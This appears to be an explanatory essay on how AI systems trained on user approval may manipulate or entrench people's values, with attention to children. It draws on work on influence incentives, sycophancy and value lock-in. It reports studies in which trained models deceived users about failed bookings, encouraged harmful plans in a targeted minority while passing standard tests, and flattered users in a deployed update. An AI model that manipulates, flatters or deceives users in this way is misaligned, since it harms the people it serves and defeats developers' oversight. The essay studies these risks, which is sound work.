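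The reverse can also happen. Suppose she starts out wanting finished solutions, and the tutor makes her solve problems herself, which she hates for a month and then comes to love. The numbers could be the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI personal trainer that keeps nudging a tired woman to exercise until she wants to be nudged. The mathematics is the same for the trainer as for the conspiracy theories, so an influence incentive is not in itself evidence of harm, and someone has to judge which changes are good for the pupil.

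Bob has a firm opinion that the system must overcome, but a child may have no settled preference about how to learn. If the pupil starts out indifferent and gives +10 to either kind of help in the first month, the tutor loses no reward by influencing the pupil that month and gains extra reward from the second month on.

It would also be harder to notice. Bob's first −100 would appear in the data, where a developer might see it and investigate, whereas the indifferent pupil's ratings would only go up. She would still count as influenced, because she would have formed some preference without the tutor, but she had no earlier preference for the tutor to override.

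### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem

Since influence didn't pay for Bob's system until the third step, an obvious remedy is to train systems that don't look far ahead. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 supports this idea up to a point. It covers a simple case in which a person has two possible θs, a particular action moves her from the first to the second, she can't go back, and chance plays no part. Influence becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon, with moment-by-moment scoring, if

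average score per step after the change − best average score per step without it > ε

for some positive number ε. The reason is that reaching the changed state takes a fixed number of steps and has a fixed cost, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing. However large the cost, enough later steps will make up for it. Bob's system scores 110 points less than inaction at the first step and 90 more at each later one, so it comes out ahead at the third.

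The theorem shows that a lasting increase in how easily someone is pleased is enough to make planning over a long period favour influence. It does not cover Bob, because he can change back, although the same arithmetic applies to him. A real child may also change back and has many more possible states, so the theorem is not a forecast about children.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the reward for influence whose benefits come late. But it also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations, so a recommender optimized only for the next step will keep choosing it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may reward other kinds of influence, such as getting users into a habit that is hard to break.

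There may also be no safe horizon of intermediate length. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who checked only at 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence people.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. A tutor might choose each reply separately, without planning, but always choose the one with the highest predicted end-of-term rating. That rating depends on everything the tutor and the pupil do until then. Each time developers retrain the predictor on the latest version's results, the tutor gets better at choosing replies that lead to high ratings. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated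 retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole term. The match would be rougher in practice, because data are noisier and pupils also change for other reasons.

Chatbot training can resemble any of these cases. If users rate every reply and developers train for the total over a conversation, the objective is close to moment-by-moment scoring. If users rate the whole conversation at the end, it is close to final scoring. Standard RLHF usually optimises only the next reply, but the rater judges that reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed her. These comparisons depend on idealised assumptions, including that the conversation reveals enough about the person's θ. With paid raters, the incentive is to influence the rater rather than the user. When a child rates her own tutor, she is both rater and user, so the incentive is to influence her.

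### What training on approval has produced so far

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on user approval can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour and deceive users. The researchers repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those plans. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

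The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the tickets and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

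These experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. They are also weaker evidence about changing preferences than about exploiting existing ones. The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, and the users already wanted encouragement. The setting most like Bob's case involved hesitant users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. When they extended the horizon to up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, but they expect longer-range manipulation to become more effective as training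 methods improve.

The targeting is the most worrying result for children. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user. A child's homework questions, for example, can reveal her age. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could therefore learn to treat children differently from the adults who test it, though nobody has shown that this happens.

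A milder failure occurred in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

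OpenAI's usual tests of the new version had looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

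OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It does show that users' approval can help persuade a company to release a more flattering model despite its own doubts. But there is no sign that the model had to change the trial users' preferences before they liked it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model flatter people more. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward model gives one score to every answer that agrees and another to every answer that corrects her. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

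odds after training = odds before × e^(training pressure × score gap)

The score gap is the reward model's score for agreeing minus its score for correcting. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, a gap of one point raises this to 54% at a pressure of 1 and to 76% at a pressure of 2. If correcting scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% at a pressure of 1. Training therefore makes the higher-scoring response more common, whether that is agreeing or correcting.

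Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score answers to many factual questions, with 64 answers per question that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model generate several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the kept answers agreed with false beliefs more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Training on approval therefore produces flattery often enough to matter, though not always.

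Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why human raters might favour agreement. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, the bias towards agreement should be stronger when users rate their own conversations, as a pupil rating her AI tutor would. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. Growing up with AI could strengthen both tendencies by accustoming people to supportive answers and giving many of them the same mistaken beliefs.

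Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted flattering models more. They warn that this may lead people to use such models more, which would produce more of the ratings that reward flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for people's well-being, traces the problem to labels that reward affirmation in short evaluations.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) comes closest to Bob's case. It warns that personalised systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions, so that a system that appears to serve the user's wishes really serves its own objectives. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any such shift.

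### Rewarded influence and side effects

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive covers two cases. In the first, training rewards the influence itself, so the score goes up because the person has changed. In the second, the change is a side effect of a policy that is best for other reasons. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would give an AI no reason to change anyone, but the random behaviour might change people anyway. Some other researchers call only the first case an incentive. Carroll and colleagues include both because side effects can also do harm.

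One way to tell whether training rewards changing a person's preferences or only changes them as a side effect is to ask whether the same behaviour would still be best if the person's θ could not change. If nothing could convert Bob, three steps of conspiracy theories would earn −300 instead of +100, so with moment-by-moment scoring the training rewards the influence. By contrast, a tutor that praises everything written by a pupil who already loves praise would earn high ratings even if her tastes never changed. If years of praise also teach her to prefer it to honest criticism, that is a side effect. The GPT-4o update and most of the simulated experiments look more like the praising tutor than like Bob's system.

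The argument about childhood requires only that AI changes children's preferences as a side effect, because a lasting change feeds into later training whether or not any objective rewarded it. It would be very hard to reward an AI for how a nine-year-old it influences will rate AI at eighteen, because the developer would have to train over a nine-year horizon, which is longer than any one chatbot is likely to last. A horizon of one conversation or one school year is much more realistic, and influence that training rewards over a school year could still last into adulthood as a side effect.

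Rewarded influence would still make the loop worse, because it pushes preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, while side effects could push them in many directions. It would probably also grow stronger as training methods improved. The two kinds of influence need different remedies. If teachers rather than pupils scored the tutor, the company would have less to gain from changing what pupils like, but the tutor might learn to impress teachers, and its side effects on pupils would remain.

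## Could a whole population's values fall behind or converge while its AI still seems aligned?

An assistant can affect people's values even if nothing in its training rewards it for changing them. If it learns a woman's values from her past behaviour and keeps reflecting them back to her, it may slow changes she would otherwise have made. If everyone had such an assistant, society might be slow to respond when its circumstances changed. People who use similar assistants may also come to value the same things. In either case, a developer who checks only whether the AI agrees with its users might find nothing wrong.

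### People, assistants and a changing society

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A person's values, V, are a point in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for those of a local group. The assistant holds an estimate of these values, M, which it updates at every step:

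new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

λ is the AI's learning rate. At the default of 0.1, the new estimate is nine-tenths the old estimate and one-tenth the user's current values. M is therefore a moving average of the user's past values, in which recent values count most.

The user's own values change as follows:

new V = V + s × (peers' average − V) + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + random exploration

The term with s (0.05 by default) moves her values towards those of her friends. The term with α (0.1) moves them towards the assistant's estimate of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences its user. E is the set of values that would serve people best in their present circumstances, and the term with w (0.05) represents learning those values from experience. In an ageing society, for example, E might include more concern for the old.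 By default E moves 0.002 per step. All these numbers are simulation settings, not estimates from data.

### How far do people fall behind?

Suppose E moves steadily in one direction by v per step. People and assistants eventually move at the same speed, some distance behind it:

user's distance behind E = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

assistant's distance behind its user = v / λ

The default settings show why. The assistant closes a tenth of the gap to its user at each step, so to advance by 0.002 per step it has to be 0.02 behind her. It also pulls her back by a tenth of that gap, or 0.002 per step. To advance by 0.002 per step anyway, she has to learn 0.004 per step from experience. Learning closes only a twentieth of her distance to E at each step, so she ends up 0.08 behind E. Without the assistant's influence, she would need to learn only 0.002 per step and would be 0.04 behind.

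| Settings | User behind E | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence (α = 0) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Default influence (α = 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Default influence, faster AI (λ = 0.5) | 0.048 | 0.004 |

A developer who compared assistants with their users would find the same gap in the first three rows, although people in the third row are six times as far behind as people in the first. As in the earlier cohort example, the developer couldn't tell from this gap how far people had moved or failed to move. Users would also have little reason to complain. In the model, people are less likely to use their assistants as the gap between them grows, but at a gap of 0.02 the chance is still 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Peer influence doesn't help, because it cancels out of the population's average when everyone faces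 the same E.

The doubling from 0.04 to 0.08 depends on E moving steadily in one direction. In the paper's simulations, gradual change takes a random direction at each step, so successive changes partly cancel. If we leave out peers and exploration, the same equations then give a typical distance of about 0.0064 without AI influence and 0.0085 with it, an increase of about a third. The effect is therefore most relevant to long trends, such as the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage over the past half century.

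### Sudden change, faster updating and flattery

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in E, such as a new technology or an ecological crisis might cause. Well-being in the model depends on closeness to E, and they measured how long average well-being took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when the assistants had more influence. In one run with an extreme change, people with α at 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α at 0.5 were still far from the new E and still using their assistants when the run ended 120 steps later.

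In these equations, what the paper calls lock-in is usually a delay. After a single change in E, people whose assistants keep learning always reach the new E eventually. With the default learning rates, they cover half the distance in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 steps with α at 0.1 and 80 steps with α at 0.5. Values stay short of the new E permanently only if the assistant never updates, in which case a user with the default influence would get a third of the way there.

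Updating the assistant faster therefore works well as a remedy in the model. Recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and raising λ removed much of the delay. Tomašev and colleagues caution that rapid updating could make real systems swing back and forth. An assistant that updated within hours could also mistake a passing mood, or a brief shift like those Rahman and colleagues measured, for a change in its user's values.

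Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding how out of date the assistant is. Suppose a sudden change leaves a gap of 0.5 between a user and her assistant. She would normally use it 29% of the time, but if flattery hid 80% of the gap, she would use it 78% of the time. But in the main equations, the assistant influences her equally no matter how much she uses it. Flattery therefore leads her to delegate more decisions to an outdated assistant but doesn't hold back her values. If people who stopped using an assistant also escaped its influence, as seems likely, flattery would do more harm than the model implies.

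### Is falling behind bad, and what would children change?

The model's most questionable assumption is that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, E, and that any distance from E is a loss. If a society were becoming more authoritarian, the values that served people best might be obedience and silence, and an assistant that held people to their earlier values could protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one. The model is therefore better evidence that AI could slow changes in values than that slowing them would be bad.

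People also help create the circumstances they live in. In an extension of the model, E moves partly in response to outside pressures and partly towards the population's average values, as it would if institutions followed public opinion. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, society changes half as fast as the outside pressures when AI has no influence, and a third as fast with the default influence, because people who are slow to change also slow their institutions.

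The main model also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible to AI, that this susceptibility never changes, and that nobody is born, ages or dies. The paper describes the model as reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation, so applying it to children requires further assumptions.

If a new cohort were three times as susceptible to AI as the default user, with α at 0.3, its members would end up 0.16 behind E instead of 0.08. But if they also learned from experience three times as fast, they would be only 0.053 behind, closer to E than adults are. The result depends on whether young people are more open to AI in particular or to everything. Research on impressionable years suggests they are more open to new information in general, which would make the second case more likely, but nobody has compared the two directly.

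A child also has few past values for an assistant to learn from, so the assistant's starting point matters more. If it starts from a model trained on adults' preferences, it will draw her towards the values of earlier cohorts before it knows much about her own. As a result, generational replacement could change the population's values less.

Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2025) show in *Opinion Dynamics with Continuous Age Structure* how much newcomers can change a population's opinions. Their simulations, which don't include AI, follow 500 people who influence one another and are replaced at a fixed age by newcomers with randomly chosen opinions. When everybody listened to everybody, a population that began near one end of the opinion scale first agreed on a view there, then drifted to the middle, which was the average of the newcomers' opinions. When people listened only to those with similar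 views, newcomers sometimes started new groups in the gaps between existing ones. Both results require newcomers to arrive with opinions of their own. If AI trained on older people's preferences shaped those opinions, each new cohort would bring fewer new views.

### Could AI make people more alike?

In the main equations of Tomašev and colleagues, AI can't make people permanently more alike, because each assistant reflects only its own user. Groups in the model converge only through peer influence. But AI can also make groups more alike if developers give every assistant the same written values. Suppose two groups' best values are at +1 and −1, and each assistant gives equal weight to its user and to a written standard at 0. With the default influence, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 if they have no contact with each other, and at +0.25 and −0.25 if they do.

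In the case without contact, each assistant is 0.25 away from its user. A developer would easily see this by comparing each assistant with its own user, but would miss it by comparing averages, because the two groups' gaps are in opposite directions and the average assistant matches the average user exactly. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models how writing becomes more uniform, also treats the choice between one shared assistant and personalised ones as important.

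Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that AI could make people alike through misplaced trust. By lock-in they mean that one belief becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives disappear. In their model, people and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person tells the AI what she believes, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She takes this as independent evidence, although it already contains her own view, so she counts her view twice and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her new confidence. The group is certain to miss the truth if

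number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI > 1

With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. But an AI that averaged 100 people's views would give each person a weight of 0.01, so people would have to give the AI a weight above 1, which means trusting it more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The model is about questions with a true answer, and questions about values may not have one.

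They also had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four topics from an online debating forum. The simulated people saw the authority as an expert, but it only summarised their own beliefs. In every case their views converged near one end of the scale. By contrast, in the simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew groups from extreme views towards the middle. Such simulations may exaggerate either kind of agreement. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared what models and people marked in texts and found that the models agreed with one another several times more than with the people.

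### What has happened to real opinions?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of convergence in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. A further analysis of the most active users pointed the same way on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also covers only the topics people wrote about, and two people can hold opposite views on the same topic.

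Experiments that ask people for their opinions support the idea less. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 American adults chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Among those who discussed policy, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation on a ten-point scale) rose by about 0.1, but this was not clearly different from the change in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. By contrast, when other Americans had discussed the same proposals with one another in organised assemblies, the spread had fallen by 0.13 and the party gap by 0.31.

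Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery may be the reason, since a chatbot that supports each person's existing view gives them less reason to move towards anyone else's. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that AI advice made people's choices more alike on average, even though the AI was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. The effect may depend on whether people are choosing an action or stating a political opinion. Neither result shows the effect of years of use.

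People can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If everyone gives a little more weight to success, the average changes but the differences between people remain. Rahman and colleagues found this pattern when three competing chatbots briefly moved people towards personal concerns. They detected no convergence in how participants ranked their values or in the advice participants wrote, which drew on their own conversations. One task later, however, chatbot users varied less than the comparison group in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Each group had 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest convergence.

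If people write more alike, that is only weak evidence that they think more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that language models may standardise both. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined wording and approach separately in programs submitted to online data-science contests. He found that the code had become more alike in its wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had.

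A shift in the average could still matter a great deal. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve people's social media posts without changing their meaning. The models slanted the posts anyway, largely in the same directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In the researchers' mathematical model, these small slants build up as people respond to one another's edited posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives their original opinion a weight of 20% and what they read 80%. If the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, one edit turns 0.5 into 0.53, but the population settles at about 0.59.

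### What could keep values varied?

Competition between AI companies may preserve less variety than the number of products suggests. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, models from six companies, including China's DeepSeek, had very similar effects on Americans' views. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political chart. Models do differ on some questions, especially those about their makers' countries. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), only DeepSeek and a model from the French company Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands. A child who switches between two American chatbots is unlikely to encounter a difference that large.

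Peers can reduce the variety of values in a population or preserve it. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, ten groups with different circumstances blended together when people had random friends, but separated into distinct clusters when people could regularly replace their friends with others who shared their values. Teenagers choose their friends more freely than younger children do, so at that age peers may protect differences between groups while increasing conformity within each group.

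Families are a more independent source of variety in values for now, because today's parents grew up without chatbots. But their influence may not last. Twin studies suggest that the home matters less for political attitudes once children leave it, and the next generation of parents will have grown up with AI.

Young people might also reject what AI offers them. The main equations don't include this reaction, but a negative α can represent it. At α = −0.05, users would be 0.02 behind E, closer than if AI had no influence. Rebellion doesn't guarantee variety, though, because a whole cohort tired of the same cheerful, even-handed chatbot might move away from it in the same direction. American teenagers' lukewarm feelings about AI show that some resistance is possible, but not that teenagers would resist its influence on their values.

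History gives some reason to doubt that a shared technology makes everyone alike. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures from 1981 to 2022, as the internet spread around the world. National values grew further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest, but neighbouring countries became more similar. These findings may not apply to AI, because the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, and television and websites did not adapt their answers to each child. If children in different regions grow up with AI that reflects different governments and companies, it could strengthen the same pattern, making people more alike within each region while the regions move further apart.

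## When is it legitimate to shape a child's values?

Every child's values come partly from other people. Parents take their children to church or football, and schools teach pupils to share and tell the truth, usually without asking whether the children agree. Anyone who objects to AI's influence on children therefore has to explain how it differs from influences that most people accept or even demand.

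An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. Nina gets an AI companion when she is nine. Until then, she has played games mainly to be with her friends. The companion keeps score, tells her how she ranks against other children and responds most enthusiastically when she wins. By 25 she loves competition, both at work and in sport, and is glad she does. She also rates AI systems' replies and prefers those that push people to outdo others. The company that made her companion trains its new models on such ratings.

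### The argument that AI is nothing new

A defender of the company could argue as follows.

1. Nobody chooses the upbringing that forms her first values.
2. She can revise those values only by using other values she already has, which also go back to her upbringing.
3. Society still treats an adult's values as her own, and lets her vote, marry and refuse medical treatment according to them.
4. So values can have full authority even if they come from an influence that the person did not choose.
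5. An AI companion is one more influence of that kind.
6. Nina's preferences therefore have as much authority as anyone else's, and AI's part in forming them raises no special problem.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Cushing (2017), in *Self made*, quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that "literal self-creation is not just empirically, but logically, impossible". Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to explain why. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out the consequences of who she already was. If it doesn't, it came from chance or from outside, so she didn't create it. Tracing her values back leads eventually to a small child who was in no position to choose any.

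The fifth premise is also plausible. An online essay, *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, gives the hypothetical example of Gail, who has a casual interest in archery. A video service tries to respect Gail's existing tastes by recommending archery videos, and these turn the interest into an obsession. A friend who was keen on archery could have had the same effect. Any source of new experiences can change what people want, even if it only tries to serve their existing wants.

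The weak step is the last one, because Premise 4 shows only that an unchosen influence doesn't by itself discredit a value, not that every unchosen influence is acceptable. A cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure also gives people values through a process they didn't choose, and few people would excuse it by pointing out that all values have causes.

The conclusion also conflates Nina's rights, the company's conduct and the quality of the evidence. Nina surely has the same right as other adults to have her preferences counted. That right doesn't show that the company was entitled to encourage those preferences, or that her ratings are a good test of its products. Similarly, a man whose father beat him has a full right to vote, but that doesn't excuse the father. If the man believed that beatings do children no harm, his opinion wouldn't settle whether they do.

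### Scale, profit and judging one's own work

Scale is the most obvious difference between AI and a parent. A father who loves winning may pass this on to two or three children, who will meet plenty of people with other priorities. An AI companion with the same slant could influence millions of children, including many of the children's friends who might otherwise have offset its influence. *AI models inherently alter "human values"* adds that an institution lends its authority to a model it adopts, so people may take the model's output for truth rather than opinion. The essay exaggerates in treating this as unique to AI, since churches and states have long presented their opinions as truth.

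National curricula also reach millions of children, so scale alone can't make influence illegitimate, but influence on that scale does need stronger justification. Most countries let parents teach their children almost any view of life, but expect a national curriculum to go through some public process.

A second difference is that companies want to make money. Toymakers and television channels do too, and a swimming school can charge for lessons that are very good for a child. Profit matters when the company's interests diverge from the child's. If ranked games keep children using the companion for longer, the company has a reason to keep offering those games even if they make some children anxious. This objection applies only to some AI, and has little force against a tutor from a charity that has no interest in how long children use it.

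The third difference comes from the feedback loop, in which the company's later systems have to satisfy preferences that its earlier systems helped form. Nina's companion taught her to enjoy competition, so she gives the next competitive companion good ratings. The company is like a student who trains her own examiner. This would be a problem even if the company had only a few thousand users and no shareholders, as long as those users also judged its systems.

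### Schools also form the people who govern them

A defender of the company can reasonably reply that state schools also teach children who grow up to elect the governments that run the schools. If people could never legitimately judge an institution that helped form their values, democratic education would be illegitimate too.

The political philosopher Amy Gutmann gave the best-known defence of this circle in her 1987 book *Democratic Education*. She rejects three simpler answers to who should shape future citizens. Plato gave the authority to a state that knows the good life, Locke gave it to parents, and a third tradition, which she associates with John Stuart Mill, gives it to professionals who stay neutral between ways of life. Gutmann thinks parents, citizens and professionals should share the authority, because each has a legitimate interest in what children learn.

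In *Democracy & Democratic Education*, Gutmann (1993) calls her ideal "conscious social reproduction". Citizens deliberately decide together how to educate the next generation, and must prepare it to take part in such decisions later. Two principles limit what even a large majority may do. Nonrepression forbids using education to stifle rational thought about different ways of life, and nondiscrimination forbids excluding any child from an adequate education. Neither principle requires schools to be neutral, and Gutmann argues that they should teach honesty, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, because people need these virtues to argue about everything else.

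On this view, it is acceptable to shape people's values and then defer to those values if people also learn how to reject them. Gutmann's example of good teaching is a lesson at a Brooklyn high school about whether the United States should have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The teacher kept asking the students for their reasons, and most of them tried out more than one position. People who have had many such lessons can use what they learned to oppose even their own schools.

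The division of authority also matters. *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988) describes a scheme in which the national government sets minimum standards, state and local governments add to them, and teachers are responsible for preventing majorities from simply perpetuating their own beliefs. Nina's companion has no equivalent of these teachers if the same company designs it, tests it and decides what the tests should measure.

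It also fails the "conscious" part of the ideal. Nobody decided that children should become more competitive, since the company was only trying to make a popular product. The defender could answer that most of culture works this way, and that no society could vote on every song and sport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* notes Gutmann's point that informal institutions often educate people without meaning to. Gutmann also includes private authorities among those who shape a democracy's culture. The case for public control is therefore strongest where AI becomes part of schooling or reaches most children, and weaker for a niche product.

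Estonia's school programme comes closer to Gutmann's ideal, because an elected government is accountable for it and the application prompts students to think before it helps them. But the programme's standard of good tutoring comes from educational psychologists, and Gutmann would not leave such choices to experts alone. She would also reject an AI tutor that taught blind loyalty to the government, even if most voters wanted one.

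The comparison with schools may also exaggerate how much schools shape the values by which they are later judged. Gutmann cites studies in which conventional civics courses in the United States had little effect on students' political knowledge, trust or tolerance. The Chinese textbook had clearer but still modest effects. If AI companions turned out to be much more persuasive, safeguards that are adequate for schools might be too weak for them.

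### Does the child keep an open future?

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". He meant rights that only an adult can use, such as choosing a career or a religion. Adults hold these rights in trust for the child. *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* explains that adults can violate them "in advance" by removing options before the child is old enough to choose. For example, cutting off a child's legs violates her future right to walk where she likes. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), Feinberg wanted children to enter adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

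By this criterion, the companion would clearly wrong Nina if it took up so much of her time that she never learned to read well or make friends. Her love of competition is a harder case, because at 25 she can still join a choir or work for a charity but doesn't much want to. The companion changed her inclinations, and Feinberg's right protects only her opportunities. If a change in inclination counted as a lost option, then successfully teaching a child to be kind would count as taking away her option to be a bully.

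There is also no neutral way to count options. Growing up in a traditional Amish community closes off many careers, but it also makes possible a kind of communal and religious life that an outsider can't simply take up at 18. Someone who says that the wider society offers more options has already decided which differences between lives matter. In a passage quoted in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education* (Hauptli, 2026), Gutmann argues that children need some limits before they can choose rationally, because people who have no idea who they are face endless and meaningless choices.

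Feinberg partly avoided this problem by saying that adults should support a child's natural tendencies. But the company could then say that Nina was always a little competitive and that the companion only brought it out, which would be hard to disprove after sixteen years.

Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that children have no distinctive right to an open future. He thinks that justified claims about an open future rest on the child's interests or on other, less controversial rights. That seems correct for Nina. If the companion wronged her, the explanation must include something more specific than a loss of options, such as anxiety, lost friendships or manipulation.

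### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences. In his account, as summarised in Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015), a person's options shrink and her preferences shift to match them without her noticing. Her satisfaction then looks the same as resignation to a poor situation. Martha Nussbaum adds that such a preference is a problem only if the person ends up preferring something worse.

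Suppose Nina had few children to play with and the companion offered only ranked games. She might have come to love winning because she couldn't have company without competing. Elster's test would then give a reason to doubt her preference, without anyone having to decide whether competitiveness is bad.

But suppose instead that she had plenty of friends and the companion only made winning more exciting. Her options didn't shrink, so the companion's influence passes Elster's test, even though it was just as strong. This is a serious gap, because the companion may well change preferences by making some options more attractive rather than by removing others. Nussbaum's condition doesn't fill the gap, since it concerns the results of reduced options. It also requires judging whether a competitive life is worse, which is hard because competition makes some people excellent surgeons and others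 miserable.

The test may become more useful if AI changes the options available to a whole cohort. If most of Nina's friends spent their afternoons with AI companions, she would have fewer people to play with, and a preference for her companion's games would look more like an adjustment to the lack of playmates.

### Will she be glad later?

Parents often tell a reluctant child, such as one who doesn't want piano lessons, that she will thank them one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this idea, which he called future-oriented consent. He described parental control as a wager that the child will eventually see its wisdom. As Howard points out, the idea has the advantage of making parents consider the child's own point of view, and it can also guide them when people disagree about what is good for her.

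Howard's counterexample is an old French clown from the Fratellini family. In a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling, the clown said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. His gratitude doesn't make the act permissible. John Rawls gave a similar example of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon her beliefs and afterwards approve of the treatment. Her approval doesn't justify the treatment if the treatment is the only reason she approves.

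Probability shows why such approval is weak evidence. Call the companion's influence good if it made Nina's life better on the whole, and bad if it made her life worse. After she endorses it,

odds that it was good = odds before × P(she endorses it | good) / P(she endorses it | bad)

Suppose an AI companion shaped a child's values so effectively that there is a 95% chance she would later endorse its influence if it was good, and a 90% chance if it was bad. If the influence was initally as likely to be good as bad, her endorsement raises the probability that it was good to only 51%. Now suppose an aunt who never used a companion would approve with a probability of 80% if the influence was good and 30% if it was bad. The aunt's approval would raise the probability to 73%. These numbers are invented, but in general, endorsement is informative only if the person would probably have withheld it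 had the influence been bad, and an influence that shapes the person judging it makes that less likely.

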